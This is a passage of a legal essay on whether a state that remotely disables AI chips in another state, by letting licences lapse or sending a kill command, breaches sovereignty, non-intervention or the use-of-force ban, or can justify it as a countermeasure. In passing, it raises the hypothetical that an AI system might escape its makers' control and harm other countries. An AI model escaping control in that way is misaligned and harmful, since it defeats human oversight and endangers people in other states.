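| Germany | Physical harm, or substantial loss of function, above a minimum | Probably a breach if the chips stay off |
| Costa Rica | Harmful effects, which can include loss of function | Probably a breach |
| France | Any effect that a state produces on French territory by digital means | A breach |
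| African Union | Any unauthorised access, however slight the harm | A breach, unless someone with authority allowed it |

The African Union's position, adopted in early 2024, matters because the organisation has 55 members and few of them had published their own views. The European Union followed with a common declaration in November 2024. According to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, a report on a CCDCOE study, that declaration is the only position on record for ten NATO members. Another 17 allies have published their own, most recently Belgium in 2025 and Slovenia in 2026. Most allies treat sovereignty as a rule that states can violate. They would probably find a violation where an operation caused substantial harm but not where its effects were negligible, and judge everything in between case by case.

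New Zealand and Thailand also published positions in 2025, shortly before a UN working group on the subject finished its work. Digital Watch's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* quotes Thailand's view that an operation that falls short of a use of force can still be an internationally wrongful act. A third edition of the Tallinn Manual was still in progress in June 2025, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, two of whose staff contributed to it. The new edition does not seem to have appeared, so the debate still concerns the 2017 text of Rule 4.

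The American position matters most in practice because the leading chip vendor is based in the United States, but that position is unclear. Wheatley groups the United States with Britain, while ComplexDiscovery mentions only "some support" for the British view. A 2017 Pentagon memorandum rejected a separate rule of sovereignty, but Chatham House notes that other American officials have spoken as if sovereignty did limit cyber operations. A state may be exempt from a customary rule if it has objected consistently since before the rule formed. Britain could try to claim this exemption, but the United States would have more trouble doing so because its objections have not been consistent.

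There is also little state practice behind the rule. Wheatley cites a survey by the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Liis Vihul, who found only five cases outside cyberspace in which one state had expressly accused another of breaking a rule of sovereignty. Studies of cyber operations found none. The operations studied included Shamoon, an attack blamed on Iran that destroyed the hard drives of tens of thousands of computers in Saudi Arabia. Its scale was fairly close to that of disabling 100,000 chips, and the Saudi government did not invoke sovereignty. But the victim of a secret operation often cannot prove who was behind it and may not want to reveal what it knows. A shutdown by licence or signed command would be much easier to trace, so B would have less reason to keep quiet.

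### Enforcing a limit on another state's territory

Wheatley thinks a rule of sovereignty exists but is much narrower than Rule 4. On this view, the rule forbids a state from sending agents to carry out cyber operations on another state's territory, and from remotely exercising governmental authority there, such as when police collect evidence. Other remote operations do not breach it, even if they disrupt an election. This seems to favour A, which sends no agents and collects no evidence.

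B could still argue that a shutdown exercises governmental authority. After a valid exit from the AI treaty, only B may decide how much computing its companies can do. If A stops a company's chips because the company has trained a model above the old limit, A is enforcing a regulation inside B. Chatham House gives the example of FBI agents who telephone bankers in Switzerland and make them fill in a questionnaire under threat of a subpoena. The agents stay in the United States and damage nothing, but only Switzerland may enforce the law on Swiss territory. Stopping 40,000 of a company's processors applies A's rules abroad more forcefully than those calls apply American rules.

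A would answer that it is only enforcing conditions attached to its exports, as governments routinely do. But governments usually enforce such conditions by fining companies within their reach or refusing them new goods, and stopping a machine in another country goes further. B's argument is strong because it does not depend on how much harm the shutdown does, and even a sceptic like Wheatley accepts the rule it rests on. The argument is strongest if A disables chips as a penalty for a particular training run, and much weaker if A withdraws its service from all of B's chip owners because the treaty relationship has ended.

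### When nobody has broken in

This analysis assumes that State A has interfered with State B's chips. That is open to question, because the lock was part of the chips when B bought them and everyone knew it was there. Unlike a hacker, who exploits a flaw to get into a machine against the owner's wishes, A's vendor uses a key that the chip was built to recognise.

A sovereignty claim probably fails if the chips stop working because a licence lapsed. The African Union's position depends on unauthorised access, and a lapse gives nobody access. The Canadian and German positions depend on harm, and a chip whose licence has expired has already done all the work that A authorised.

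France's wording gives B its best chance, because it covers any effect that a foreign state produces on French territory "by digital means", and a lapse is arguably such an effect. Read literally, though, the wording would also make it unlawful for a government agency to close a foreign user's account, and France probably did not mean this.

A disabling command is different, since A's vendor does reach into a machine in B. A can argue that the owner authorised the access by agreeing to install the vendor's updates. That agreement would help the vendor in a dispute with the owner, but it is not B's consent. If B passed a law on the day it left the treaty forbidding foreign disabling commands, A could hardly claim that B had authorised the next one.

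Canada and Germany apply a test based on harm, so disabling chips with a valid signature can breach sovereignty just as using a stolen password can, if the machines stop for the same length of time. Openly disclosing the lock is therefore a good defence when a state lets the chips' authorisation lapse, but a poor one when it sends a command to shut them down. It would be no defence if the chips also had a second, hidden switch.

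### How long the chips stay off, and what they were doing

Canada gives the example that an operation forcing the victim to reboot a machine or reinstall its operating system is probably not a violation of sovereignty, while one that causes significant harm and requires the repair or replacement of physical components is a violation. A disabling command fits neither example well. It breaks no part of the chip, but the owner cannot fix the problem by reinstalling software, because the chip accepts only firmware that the vendor has signed.

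The sensible way to fill this gap is to look at how long the owners go without their machines. The chips in B are worth about $3.1 billion. If they have a working life of five years, an assumption that is generous for hardware that dates so quickly, each day of shutdown wastes roughly:

$3.1 billion ÷ (5 × 365 days) ≈ $1.7 million

An hour's interruption would waste about $70,000 of chip life across the whole country, which most governments would probably call negligible. A month would waste about $51 million, not counting the work the chips would have done. If the vendor never restored them, the owners would have to buy new ones, just as if A had destroyed them. Canada considers that a series of small operations can together amount to a violation, so on that view A could not rely on each interruption being small if it switched the chips off for an hour every day for a year.

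Permanent damage is a much simpler case, because almost every government that accepts sovereignty as a rule would consider ruining the chips a breach. State A could not reverse the damage when a dispute ended. Destruction on this scale would also be a use of force only if it met a higher threshold.

The use of the chips matters as well as their number. If the 30,000 chips owned by B's government were running its tax system, stopping them would interfere with a governmental function even if the economic effect was small. The Czech Republic gives the similar example of ransomware that encrypts a government's computers and significantly delays pension payments. If the chips were instead producing advertising for a state-owned company, the government's ownership would not make that a governmental function.

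Stopping chips that B's government does not own could also meet the governmental functions test. A public hospital in B, for example, might keep its records with the cloud company from C. Canada holds that blocking access to patients' records can violate sovereignty if it puts their health or lives at risk, and it counts the services patients depend on as governmental functions. Chatham House's shorter list of functions would probably leave the hospital out, and B would then have to rely on the territorial test. To lower its legal risk, the disabling state would have to find out what the chips were doing before it stopped them, which cannot be learned from a licence counter.

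### What B is free to decide

If A is Britain, or a court accepts the British view, the legality of a shutdown that does not amount to force will depend mainly on the rule against intervention. In paragraph 205 of its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice set out two elements of unlawful intervention. The act must concern a matter that the other state is free to decide, such as its political or economic system or its foreign policy, and it must use coercion. Persuasion is therefore lawful however important the matter, and coercing a state over something it has no right to do is not intervention.

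Whether to belong to a treaty is a question of foreign policy, which B may decide freely as long as the treaty lets it leave. If B's withdrawal was invalid, B is still bound and has no free choice to protect. In a dispute like the one over North Korea's withdrawal, the two sides would therefore disagree about whether this part of the test is met.

B is probably also free to build AI once it has withdrawn. The Court's closest statement concerns weapons. When the United States complained that Nicaragua's armed forces were excessive, the Court replied in paragraph 269 that international law does not limit a state's level of armaments, except by rules which that state has accepted. If custom does not limit a state's weapons, it is hard to see why it would limit its processors.

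Supporters of an AI treaty would object that tanks do harm only when somebody decides to use them, whereas an AI system might escape its makers' control and harm other countries without anyone deciding that it should. This risk is a serious reason to want a rule, but it does not show that one exists. A would do better to raise it in a plea of necessity than to argue that B's whole AI policy is no longer B's to decide. The answer would change if B planned to use its model for something unlawful, such as an attack on a neighbour, because B is not free to choose that.

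B can also give up its freedom by agreement. In paragraph 259 the Court found nothing to stop a state from binding itself, even on a domestic matter such as how it holds elections. If a survival clause keeps B's training limit in force for ten years, B is not free to exceed it during that time. It might still matter to whom B made the promise. When the United States argued that Nicaragua had committed itself to free elections, the Court found no binding commitment and added that any such promise would have been made to the Organization of American States, which alone could have monitored it. A should therefore make sure that B owes its surviving duties to the other parties individually and not only to the treaty's inspection agency.

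The international lawyer Marko Milanovic, an editor of the planned third edition of the Tallinn Manual, argues that pressure is not intervention, however coercive, if a state uses it only to make another state perform an existing legal duty. One objection is that powerful states would judge their own cases and could avoid the limits on countermeasures. He replies that the pressure must still comply with every other rule of international law, and that a state that is wrong about the duty has committed an intervention.

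This would help A only if it limited its demands to what B was legally obliged to do. Suppose B secretly trained a model above the limit while it was a party and has since left the treaty. B owes reparation for that, so A could press for it without intervening. A could not press B to rejoin, because B has no duty to belong to the treaty. When Saudi Arabia and its allies cut their links with Qatar in 2017, they issued 13 demands. Some called on Qatar to stop conduct that would have been unlawful if the accusations were true. Others, such as closing the broadcaster Al Jazeera, concerned Qatar's own policy. If A demanded both reparation and a return to the treaty, it would likewise be combining a demand B must meet with one B is free to refuse.

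### Two ways to coerce a state

The Court called coercion the essence of intervention but did not define it, and governments have not agreed on a definition since. *Does Digitalization Reshape the Principle of Non-Intervention?* (Willmer 2023) finds broad agreement that the rule applies to cyber operations but very little on how it applies. France has the loosest standard, under which digital interference that could harm the country's political, economic, social or cultural system may be enough. A long shutdown would easily meet that standard. Britain looks for an act that deprives a state of control.

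Milanovic distinguishes two forms of coercion that these definitions tend to combine. In extortion, a state makes a demand and threatens or causes harm to get its way. In control, a state makes no demand but takes away the other state's ability to decide, for example by changing the vote count in its election. The victim may not know this has happened.

Suppose A announces that B's chips will stay off until B rejoins the treaty. This is extortion, because B can still refuse but A has attached a severe penalty to refusing. On Milanovic's account, A's threat can break the rule before any chip stops working, even if B doesn't give in or A is bluffing. Caroline Krass similarly argued, as general counsel of the US Defense Department, that if coercion had to succeed to be unlawful, states that had built up their resistance would lose the protection of the law. So B would still have its claim even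 if it had stored spare licences.

It is much harder to say how serious the harm must be. On the narrowest view, only force, threats of force, and support for armed rebels count, so no ordinary chip shutdown is coercive. On a middle view, any harm that violates the victim's rights counts. A disabling command that breached B's sovereignty would then be coercive if A tied it to a demand, but a lawful licence lapse would not. On the broadest view, which Milanovic prefers, the test is the severity of the harm, and even otherwise lawful acts can be coercive.

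A threat can be unlawful even when the threatened act and the demand would each be lawful on their own. National laws on blackmail work this way. Someone who learns that an acquaintance is having an affair may usually tell the betrayed spouse, and may ask the acquaintance for money, but in many countries it is a crime to threaten to tell unless the acquaintance pays. Letting B's licences lapse could be similar. A may have no duty to renew them, and it can ask B to return to the treaty, but it might still break the law by making renewal depend on B's return.

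The severity of the loss would depend on B's circumstances. The 100,000 chips are about half a per cent of the world's stock, but losing them would be severe if they are nearly all that B has and the few companies that could replace them are subject to the authority of A or its allies. A large country with a million other chips would notice the loss but could hardly say it had no real choice.

Now suppose A says nothing and stops the chips to make large training runs in B impossible. Because A has made no demand, only the control form of coercion could apply. A intends to take a decision away from B, which meets the intent requirement of governments such as New Zealand's. If a hospital lost its records, that harm would be unintended. B might have a sovereignty claim for the hospital, but probably not a separate claim that A intervened in its health policy.

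B would also have to show that it had really lost control, which is less obvious than it seems. Say that B has another 1,000 H100s without locks. On the figures that Scher and colleagues use, 16 such chips need about 730 days for a run of 10^24 operations, so 1,000 of them working equally efficiently would need:

730 days × 16 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 11.7 days

B could still train a model above the old treaty limit in under two weeks, but it could not match leading developers, who may use more than 100,000 chips at a time. Whether A has deprived B of control therefore depends on how one describes B's policy. A has only slowed a policy of training models above the treaty limit, but it has stopped a policy of competing with leading developers. Milanovic would also count a failed attempt as intervention if A meant to take control, but no court has held this for computer operations.

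The claim faces a further difficulty because Australia and New Zealand refer to control over matters or functions that are inherently sovereign. A government programme to build AI for the armed forces fits that description well, but a private company training chatbots does not. B could still say that A is overriding B's policy of letting its companies train them. The claim is therefore stronger for the 30,000 government chips than for the company's 40,000.

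State C could not rely on either form of coercion. Its cloud company loses money, but A is not trying to change or take over any decision by C's government.

### Economic pressure, and machines already in B

A's main defence would be that states constantly put economic pressure on each other and that this is usually lawful. Nicaragua had argued that the end of American aid, the cut in its sugar quota and the trade embargo together amounted to unlawful intervention, even if some of them were lawful separately. The International Court of Justice disagreed, and in paragraph 245 it did not accept that "such action on the economic plane as is here complained of" breached the rule against intervention. The embargo did breach the 1956 commercial treaty, but that was a separate claim.

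The Court gave no reasons, so its ruling can be read broadly, to mean that economic pressure is never intervention, or narrowly, to mean that these particular measures did not amount to it. The narrow reading fits the words "as is here complained of" and seems better, although state practice has mostly followed the broad one. The United States has kept up its embargo on Cuba for more than six decades with the open aim of changing the Cuban system, and other governments have condemned it in the UN General Assembly without establishing that such embargoes break customary law.

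Western governments used to be the firmest defenders of economic pressure, but have become less so as they have started to face it themselves. Willmer notes that Germany objected to American sanctions on the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline as interference in its internal affairs. In 2023 the European Union adopted a regulation that lets it act against economic coercion, meaning trade and investment measures that other countries use to influence the sovereign choices of the EU or its members. The regulation treats some of this coercion as a violation of international law, which would be hard to reconcile with the broad reading of paragraph 245.

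Even if an embargo is always lawful, disabling chips that are already in B may not be. The measures against Nicaragua cut off American money, buyers and goods, but they left Nicaragua with what it already had. In the same judgment, the Court treated the mines that the United States had laid in Nicaragua's harbours differently. The mines also damaged trade, but they did so inside Nicaragua's waters, and the Court found breaches of its sovereignty and of the ban on force. Although a disabling command does not explode as the mines did, the comparison suggests that an act causing economic harm is not a mere trade measure just because its motive is economic.

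A state that freezes foreign assets in its own banks uses authority over its own territory. A has no such authority over chips in a data centre in B, which limits how far it can rely on asset freezes as a precedent, even though they also deprive a state of property it already owns. When Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, the reserves were held largely in those governments' countries, or in their currencies and financial institutions.

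A licence lapse is closer to an ordinary embargo. After the 1979 revolution, the United States stopped supplying parts for the F-14 fighters it had sold to Iran, and Iran had to strip some aircraft to keep others flying. The planes were Iranian property on Iranian soil, but the United States withheld only further supply. A can say that it, too, is only withholding further supply when it lets a weekly licence lapse. The main differences are speed and completeness, since Iran kept some of its F-14s flying for decades and B's chips would all stop in a week or two. Those differences matter under a test of severity but may not under paragraph 245, where A's position would be fairly safe if it let the licences lapse without making any demand. A would lose much of that safety if it sought leverage by demanding that B rejoin.

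No government appears to have said publicly how either rule applies to locks in AI chips. The closest statement is a position paper that China submitted in July 2026 to the first full meeting of the UN's new permanent forum on cyber security. According to *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, every country has the right to choose its own path for developing AI, and its own AI technologies and products, without being "coerced into taking sides". In the full text, *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), the Ministry also complains that others have deliberately severed supply chains. The paper would support B against a demand to rejoin the treaty. It would help B less against a lapse with no demand attached, because A could reply that B exercised this right when it chose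 to buy chips with locks.

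## When a shutdown amounts to a use of force

If disabling State B's chips counted as a use of force, State A could not defend the shutdown as a countermeasure, because countermeasures must not involve force. A would also have trouble relying on consent that B gave years earlier. It would need another justification, such as self-defence or authorization from the UN Security Council.

### What Article 2(4) forbids

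Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans "the threat or use of force" by one state against another, and so does customary international law. Force here means armed force. According to CCDCOE's *Use of force*, the states that drafted the Charter expressly rejected a proposal to extend the ban beyond armed force, so it does not cover economic pressure. A Dutch advisory report, which the Dutch government quotes in its official position, gives suspending trade and freezing assets as examples of such pressure. If A only refused to sell B more chips, it would not be using force, even if B's AI industry collapsed.

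A state can use force without firing a shot. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that the United States had used force by arming and training the contras, but not by giving them money. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court added that the UN Charter's rules apply to any use of force, "regardless of the weapons employed". Governments now accept that a computer operation can violate those rules.

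The ban on the use of force also covers threats. If A warned that it would burn out B's chips unless B rejoined the AI treaty, the warning would be unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful too.

The Court reserved the term "armed attack" for the "most grave" forms of force, and only an armed attack entitles the victim to use force in self-defence. The United States holds that any unlawful force triggers that right, and CCDCOE's *Self defence* calls it an outlier for this. On the majority view, if A used force against B unlawfully but the force fell short of an armed attack, B would have no right to respond with force such as a missile strike.

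### The scale and effects test

Under Rule 69 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a cyber operation is a use of force when its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that qualifies as a use of force. Scale refers to the amount of harm, and effects to the kind of harm. The manual's experts took the phrase from the Nicaragua judgment, in which the International Court of Justice used it to identify armed attacks. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, found no state that objected to the manual's use of the phrase, and both NATO and the African Union have adopted the test.

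The comparison is fairly easy when an operation destroys something, because a bomb would have done the same. It is much harder when machines only stop. For those cases the manual lists eight factors that governments would probably weigh:

| Factor | What it asks | The shutdown in B |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly does it harm people or property? | Not at all if only training stops; very badly if patients die |
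| Immediacy | How soon do the effects appear? | At once after a command; over a week or so after a lapse, which leaves time to negotiate |
| Directness | How many steps separate the act from the harm? | One step to a stopped chip, several more to a patient's death |
| Invasiveness | How far does it intrude into the other state's systems? | A command enters machines in B, though through the vendor's own channel; a lapse enters none |
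| Measurability | Can anyone count the harm? | Yes: 100,000 chips, and about $1.7 million of chip life wasted each day |
| Military character | Are armed forces involved? | Not if A's trade regulator acts against civilian chips; yes if A's military acts or the chips serve B's |
| State involvement | How closely is a government tied to the act? | Very closely if A's regulator refuses to sign or A orders the command |
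| Presumptive legality | Is this kind of act normally lawful? | A lapse resembles an ordinary trade restriction; a command does not |

Severity is the only factor that can by itself settle whether a shutdown is a use of force. Schmitt and Pakkam think other states would be unlikely to treat a highly invasive operation as force if it caused only inconvenience, such as a temporary loss of service. A command that disables chips briefly fits that description.

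Measurability is perhaps the oddest factor. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024) explains that the easier the consequences are to quantify, the more readily others will accept that they affected a state's interests. B could count its stopped chips exactly, but an exact count would not make the loss more violent.

The factors are predictions about how governments will react, and the Netherlands notes that they are not binding criteria. Schmitt, who edited the manual, proposed an early version of the factors in 1999, so he is not a neutral judge of their success. But Denmark has endorsed the manual's list, and France, Sweden and the United States use similar ones. Governments leave some factors out and add others, so two governments could apply the same test to the same shutdown and disagree.

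### Four levels of harm

Suppose the shutdown only stops B's training runs, without breaking anything or hurting anyone. Developers normally save their progress during training, so B would lose time more than data. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, Gary Corn and Eric Jensen consider how the United States might sabotage China's AI development, and conclude that corrupting its training data would be unlikely to amount to force. Stopping the processors seems no more violent. The French position leaves one possible exception, because France says that penetrating its military systems to compromise its defences could be force. If some of the government's 30,000 chips were training a model for B's armed forces, B could make the same argument.

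If commercial services fail as well, B's losses are economic, and few governments would call them force. The Netherlands says it cannot rule out that an operation with a very serious financial or economic impact is a use of force, and Denmark takes a similar view of one that disrupts a country's financial system. Norway goes further, saying that digital sabotage causing widespread economic effects and destabilisation may violate Article 2(4). Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, considers this too broad, because the ban is aimed at violence and other rules deal with economic harm. Even on Norway's view, B's losses would have to be enormous. Lost business could come to several times the $51 million of chip life wasted each month, and a national economy could still absorb it.

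Governments are most divided over a shutdown that stops hospital systems, power dispatch or payments before anyone is hurt. CCDCOE's *Scenario 03* considers a similar case, in which one state's intelligence service cuts off electricity to tens of thousands of homes in another, some of them for days. It treats this as doubtful as a use of force, because there are no injuries or physical damage. Italy calls the question controversial, but thinks a broader definition could be justified because modern societies depend so heavily on computers. France does not require physical damage, and would look at the circumstances, who was behind the operation, how deeply it intruded, its actual or intended effects and the nature of the target. Buchan reads the positions of the European Union, New Zealand and Costa Rica as also allowing for force without physical harm, and agrees with them. A long shutdown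 of the power dispatch system would probably give B a serious argument under any of these views.

Most lawyers would treat a shutdown as a use of force only if it killed people or wrecked equipment. The United States gives the examples of operations that cause a nuclear meltdown, open a dam above a town or crash aircraft by disabling air traffic control. If state A's command stopped the computers that balance state B's power grid and the surge destroyed transformers, few would deny that A had used force. The same is true if A ruined the chips themselves, since bombing them would plainly be force.

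A UN working group could have clarified the threshold before it finished in July 2025. Brazil, the Netherlands, Britain and Finland wanted specific wording, while Israel, Russia and others resisted it (Gronke and Steinbrecher, *International law*, 2026). The group removed the proposed sentence after objections (The National, 2026).

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the best-known case of code that wrecked equipment. The United States and Israel reportedly developed the malware, which researchers discovered in 2010. It infected computers at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, changed the speed of the centrifuges and made everything look normal to the operators. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* puts the damage at about 1,000 centrifuges. If A's vendor sent firmware that made B's chips overheat until they failed, the method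 would be similar and could ruin 100 times as many machines.

Many lawyers think Stuxnet was a use of force, and an opinion article in The National even classes it as an armed attack. But Corn and Jensen point out that no state, including Iran, has formally called it a use of force. The lack of a formal accusation is only weak evidence that Stuxnet was lawful. In 2020 Iran's armed forces published a definition of force that covers cyber operations causing widespread and grave material damage, which could well include Stuxnet. Iran may have had political reasons not to accuse anyone, or may not have wanted to discuss what happened inside a sensitive nuclear plant.

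B would have no precedent for claiming that A's shutdown broke the ban on the use of force, even if A destroyed every chip. Brazil observed in 2021 that, as far as was generally understood, no state had ever made such a claim about a cyberattack.

### Can a lock that B accepted be a weapon?

A would object that the chips are not a weapon against B, because no state knowingly buys a weapon aimed at itself. If B's consent is still valid and covers the shutdown, A is right that there is no unlawful force. The objection is much weaker if the consent has ended, because an ordinary object can be used as a weapon, as an airliner is when someone flies it into a building. The Dutch position is also that the effects of an operation matter, not how a state achieves them.

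Corn and Jensen mention an episode from the early 1980s in which the United States supplied the Soviet Union with sabotaged software that led to a major pipeline disaster. The Soviet users had installed the software willingly, but that would hardly have made an explosion lawful. They did not know about the sabotage, whereas B knows about the lock and can avoid relying on the chips for anything vital. That difference bears more on who caused the harm than on whether a lock can serve as a weapon.

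The objection works better for a licence lapse. If A stopped exporting insulin to B, the resulting deaths could outnumber those from a small bombing raid, but states have not treated embargoes as force. A test based only on effects would count such an embargo as force, so the test has to assume that the state did something to the victim and did not merely stop supplying it. If the lock was in the chips at the time of sale, a lapse is probably not force even when the consequences are grave, although a government that takes the Dutch wording literally might disagree.

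A lock in B's chips is not in itself a use of force. Buchan argues that placing software capable of an attack in another state's systems does not break the ban on the use of force until someone uses the software, though placing it there might amount to a threat.

### Can losing frontier AI be worse than a small raid?

If soldiers from state A crossed into state B, shot at a customs post and wounded two guards, many lawyers would call this a use of force. Tom Ruys argues that Article 2(4) of the UN Charter has no minimum level of gravity, although Olivier Corten and Mary Ellen O'Connell would exclude minor incidents. If A instead disabled all of B's advanced chips and set its economy and defences back by years, most lawyers would say that A had not used force, provided nothing was physically damaged. This difference seems wrong, because the shutdown would harm B far more than the shooting.

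B could strengthen this objection by pointing to blockades. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes a blockade of a state's ports by armed forces, even though a blockade can succeed without destroying anything. A shutdown could cut B off from computing as completely as a blockade cuts a country off from trade.

A would answer that a blockade works because the warships will fire on anyone who tries to get through, while no violence backs a chip lock. The Charter's drafters separated armed force from other pressure by kind, not by the amount of harm, and they knew that an embargo could ruin a country. Keeping that distinction also has a practical benefit, because if severe economic harm could count as force, it could more easily count as an armed attack, and states would have more excuses to respond with bombs.

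A has the better argument under current law, but the law could change. CCDCOE notes that the meaning of a general term like "force", in a treaty meant to last indefinitely, can arguably change over time. If more governments adopt Norway's view, and B depends on AI to run its economy and armed forces, B's claim will be easier to make.

### What A knew, and what it meant to do

Suppose A only wanted to stop a training run, but its command also stopped a hospital's records system and a patient died. Most scholars who have considered intent would say A did not use force, because it had no hostile intent to use force against B. They would find such intent if it was virtually certain that patients would die, since on this view a state intends the results it knows will follow.

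Buchan argues that a use of force does not require intent. The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which the United States blamed on an outdated map, is weak evidence for this. China called it a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not" but, as Buchan acknowledges, did not specifically cite the ban on force. Recent statements on cyber operations are better evidence. Australia and New Zealand count effects that a state intended "or reasonably expected", and the African Union also refers to expected effects. The United States lists intent as one factor among several.

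Even if intent does not matter, A must have caused the harm. Buchan divides this into two steps. First, the patient must have died because of the shutdown, so A would not be responsible if a power failure would have stopped the same system anyway. Second, the link must be close enough, which governments describe differently. Norway considers whether the harm was direct, which could exclude a death that occurred because a doctor had no records and prescribed the wrong drug. *Elements of 'Use of Force'* (Pobjie, 2024) would also require a physical effect with few intermediate steps, and identifies this requirement as the main obstacle to treating attacks on a power grid as force. The United States asks whether the operation "proximately" resulted in the harm. Buchan prefers to ask whether a reasonable state in A's position would have foreseen it.

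A could not escape Buchan's test by remaining ignorant of how the chips were used. A reasonable government would expect some customers of a cloud company with 30,000 chips to provide essential services. Buchan argues that a state that releases an AI system without knowing what it might attack can foresee almost anything it does. The same reasoning would apply to A if it disabled a whole cloud without finding out who used it. B could strengthen its case by sending A a list of the hospitals that depend on the chips.

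The method of shutdown matters here too. If A announces that it will stop signing licences, the cloud company can save its remaining allowance for essential customers. Petrie's example licence lasts 6.8 days, so chips partway through their licences would have about 3.4 days left on average. If the hospital needs 500 chips at a time, and the company moves the hospital's work from chip to chip while keeping the others switched off, the remaining allowance would last:

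30,000 chips × 3.4 days ÷ 500 chips ≈ 204 days

A could then reasonably expect the hospital to have more than six months to find other computers. If the company let its other customers use up the allowance and a patient died in the second week, B would struggle to show that A should have foreseen the death. A command disabling all the chips at once would leave the hospital no such reserve.

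## Disabling chips as a countermeasure

If State A's shutdown of State B's chips goes beyond retorsion (an unfriendly but lawful act), it needs a legal justification. It can qualify as a countermeasure only if State B has committed an internationally wrongful act, and lawfully withdrawing from the AI treaty is not one.

Suppose that B did break the treaty. While it was a party, its government secretly trained a model for 30 days on 20,000 of its chips. By Scher and colleagues' figures, the run used about 50 times the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations. A learns of the run and wants to disable the chips in B.

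Articles 49 to 53 of the Articles on State Responsibility set the conditions for countermeasures, and Article 54 deals with measures by states other than the injured one. The table applies the conditions to two designs. A pause stops the chips until A signs new licences or the vendor releases them. A permanent kill burns the chips out or locks them irreversibly.

| Condition | Article | A pause | A permanent kill |
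|---|---|---|---|
| B has committed a wrongful act | 49 | Required | Required |
| The measure is aimed at B | 49 | Possible, since each licence names one chip | Possible, but errors are final |
| It is meant to make B comply | 49 | Yes, if A asks only for what B owes | Doubtful, since B cannot get the chips back |
| Its effects are reversible as far as possible | 49 | Yes, except for lost time | No |
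| It involves no force and no breach of basic human rights | 50 | Yes, if A spares essential services | Burning out chips is probably force |
| It is proportionate | 51 | Depends on how many chips stop, and for how long | Very hard to show |
| A first demands compliance, gives notice and offers talks | 52 | Possible, unless the lock acts by itself | Possible, but talks could not restore the chips |
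| It ends when B complies | 53 | A lets the chips run again | Impossible |

### What A may demand

A countermeasure must aim to make B stop its breach and repair the harm, not to punish B. If the secret run is still under way and B is still bound by the treaty, A can demand that B end the run. Stopping the chips would then end the breach directly. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, argues that this is allowed because direct action can be a form of inducement, and is sometimes the only form that works.

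Once B has left the treaty, A could keep the chips off until B deletes the resulting model, if a tribunal would accept deletion as reparation. But A could not require B to rejoin the treaty before turning the chips back on.

A state also cannot lawfully use countermeasures to prevent a future breach, even an imminent one. *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2024) records agreement on this point among the European and Chinese lawyers who wrote it, though they disagree on several others. If A is worried about what B will train next year, it needs a different legal justification for disabling B's chips.

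### Proportionality in two disputes

Under Article 51, a countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights in question. The 1978 Air Services arbitration shows how flexible this test can be. Pan Am wanted to fly from the American west coast to Paris with a change to a smaller plane in London, and France objected that an aviation agreement did not allow the change. According to Quimbee's *Case concerning the Air Services Agreement of 27 March 1946*, French police sent one flight back to London without letting the passengers off. The United States proposed arbitration and meanwhile prepared to ban Air France's flights between Paris and Los Angeles. The two governments agreed to arbitrate before the ban took effect.

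In *Case Concerning Air Service Agreement*, the tribunal held that the United States had been entitled to act. It considered both the airlines' losses and the principle at stake for other air routes, and accepted that proportionality can only be judged approximately. Paul Reuter, one of the three arbitrators, accepted this approach but wrote that one could still have "serious doubts" about whether the American measures were proportionate. The majority advised restraint, calling countermeasures "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party".

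Czechoslovakia's response to Hungary's breach in the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros dispute was disproportionate. The two states had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube, but Hungary suspended its part of the work in 1989 and then abandoned it. Czechoslovakia built an alternative on its own territory, called Variant C, and in October 1992 diverted most of the river into it. According to the summary in *Case Concerning Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice found that Hungary had no right to stop work, and that Czechoslovakia could prepare Variant C but not operate it. The diversion was disproportionate because it took 80 to 90 per cent of the water in a river that Hungary had a right to share. In a dissent published by the International Court of Justice (1997), Judge Vereshchetin argued that Czechoslovakia could use Variant C as a countermeasure for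 as long as Hungary persisted in its breach.

By the same reasoning, A can prepare a lock without breaching international law and still act unlawfully by using it. The comparison with the river is weaker on proportionality, because B has no right to a share of A's chips, whereas Hungary had a right to a share of the Danube. But B does have a right to govern what happens on its territory, and the more of B's computing A stops, the more it interferes with that right.

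A rough comparison can start from the computing time B used in breach of the treaty:

20,000 chips × 30 days = 600,000 chip-days

A would take away the same amount by stopping all 100,000 chips for 6 days, or the government's 30,000 chips for 20 days. This comparison is not a legal formula, and A could fairly say that it lost the assurance that B was keeping its promises, which matters more than chip time and might justify a pause of several months. A would find it much harder to justify stopping every chip in B over a week's delay in updating the chip register.

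Governments disagree about whether A may take stronger countermeasures if B refuses to comply. The United States, Ireland and Japan have argued that proportionality should take account of what is needed to make the other state comply. The International Law Commission treats proportionality as a limit partly separate from that need. The Commission's view seems better, because otherwise A could justify almost any shutdown by pointing to B's refusal.

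### Why a permanent kill is hard to defend

Article 49 requires countermeasures to be reversible only "as far as possible". Pausing B's chips deprives it of computing time that A can never give back, and suspending an airline's flights also causes losses that can't be undone, but these losses don't make either measure unlawful. Dias explains that a state with several effective measures available must choose one whose effects it can reverse. A will therefore struggle to justify destroying the chips if it can pause them.

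Permanently disabling the chips also gives B less reason to comply. B might delete its secret model to get 100,000 chips back, but it has no such incentive once the chips are useless, and the shutdown then looks like a punishment. If A physically ruins the chips, the act is probably also a use of force, which Article 50 rules out however serious B's breach was. A permanent software lock might avoid that objection, but it would still be irreversible.

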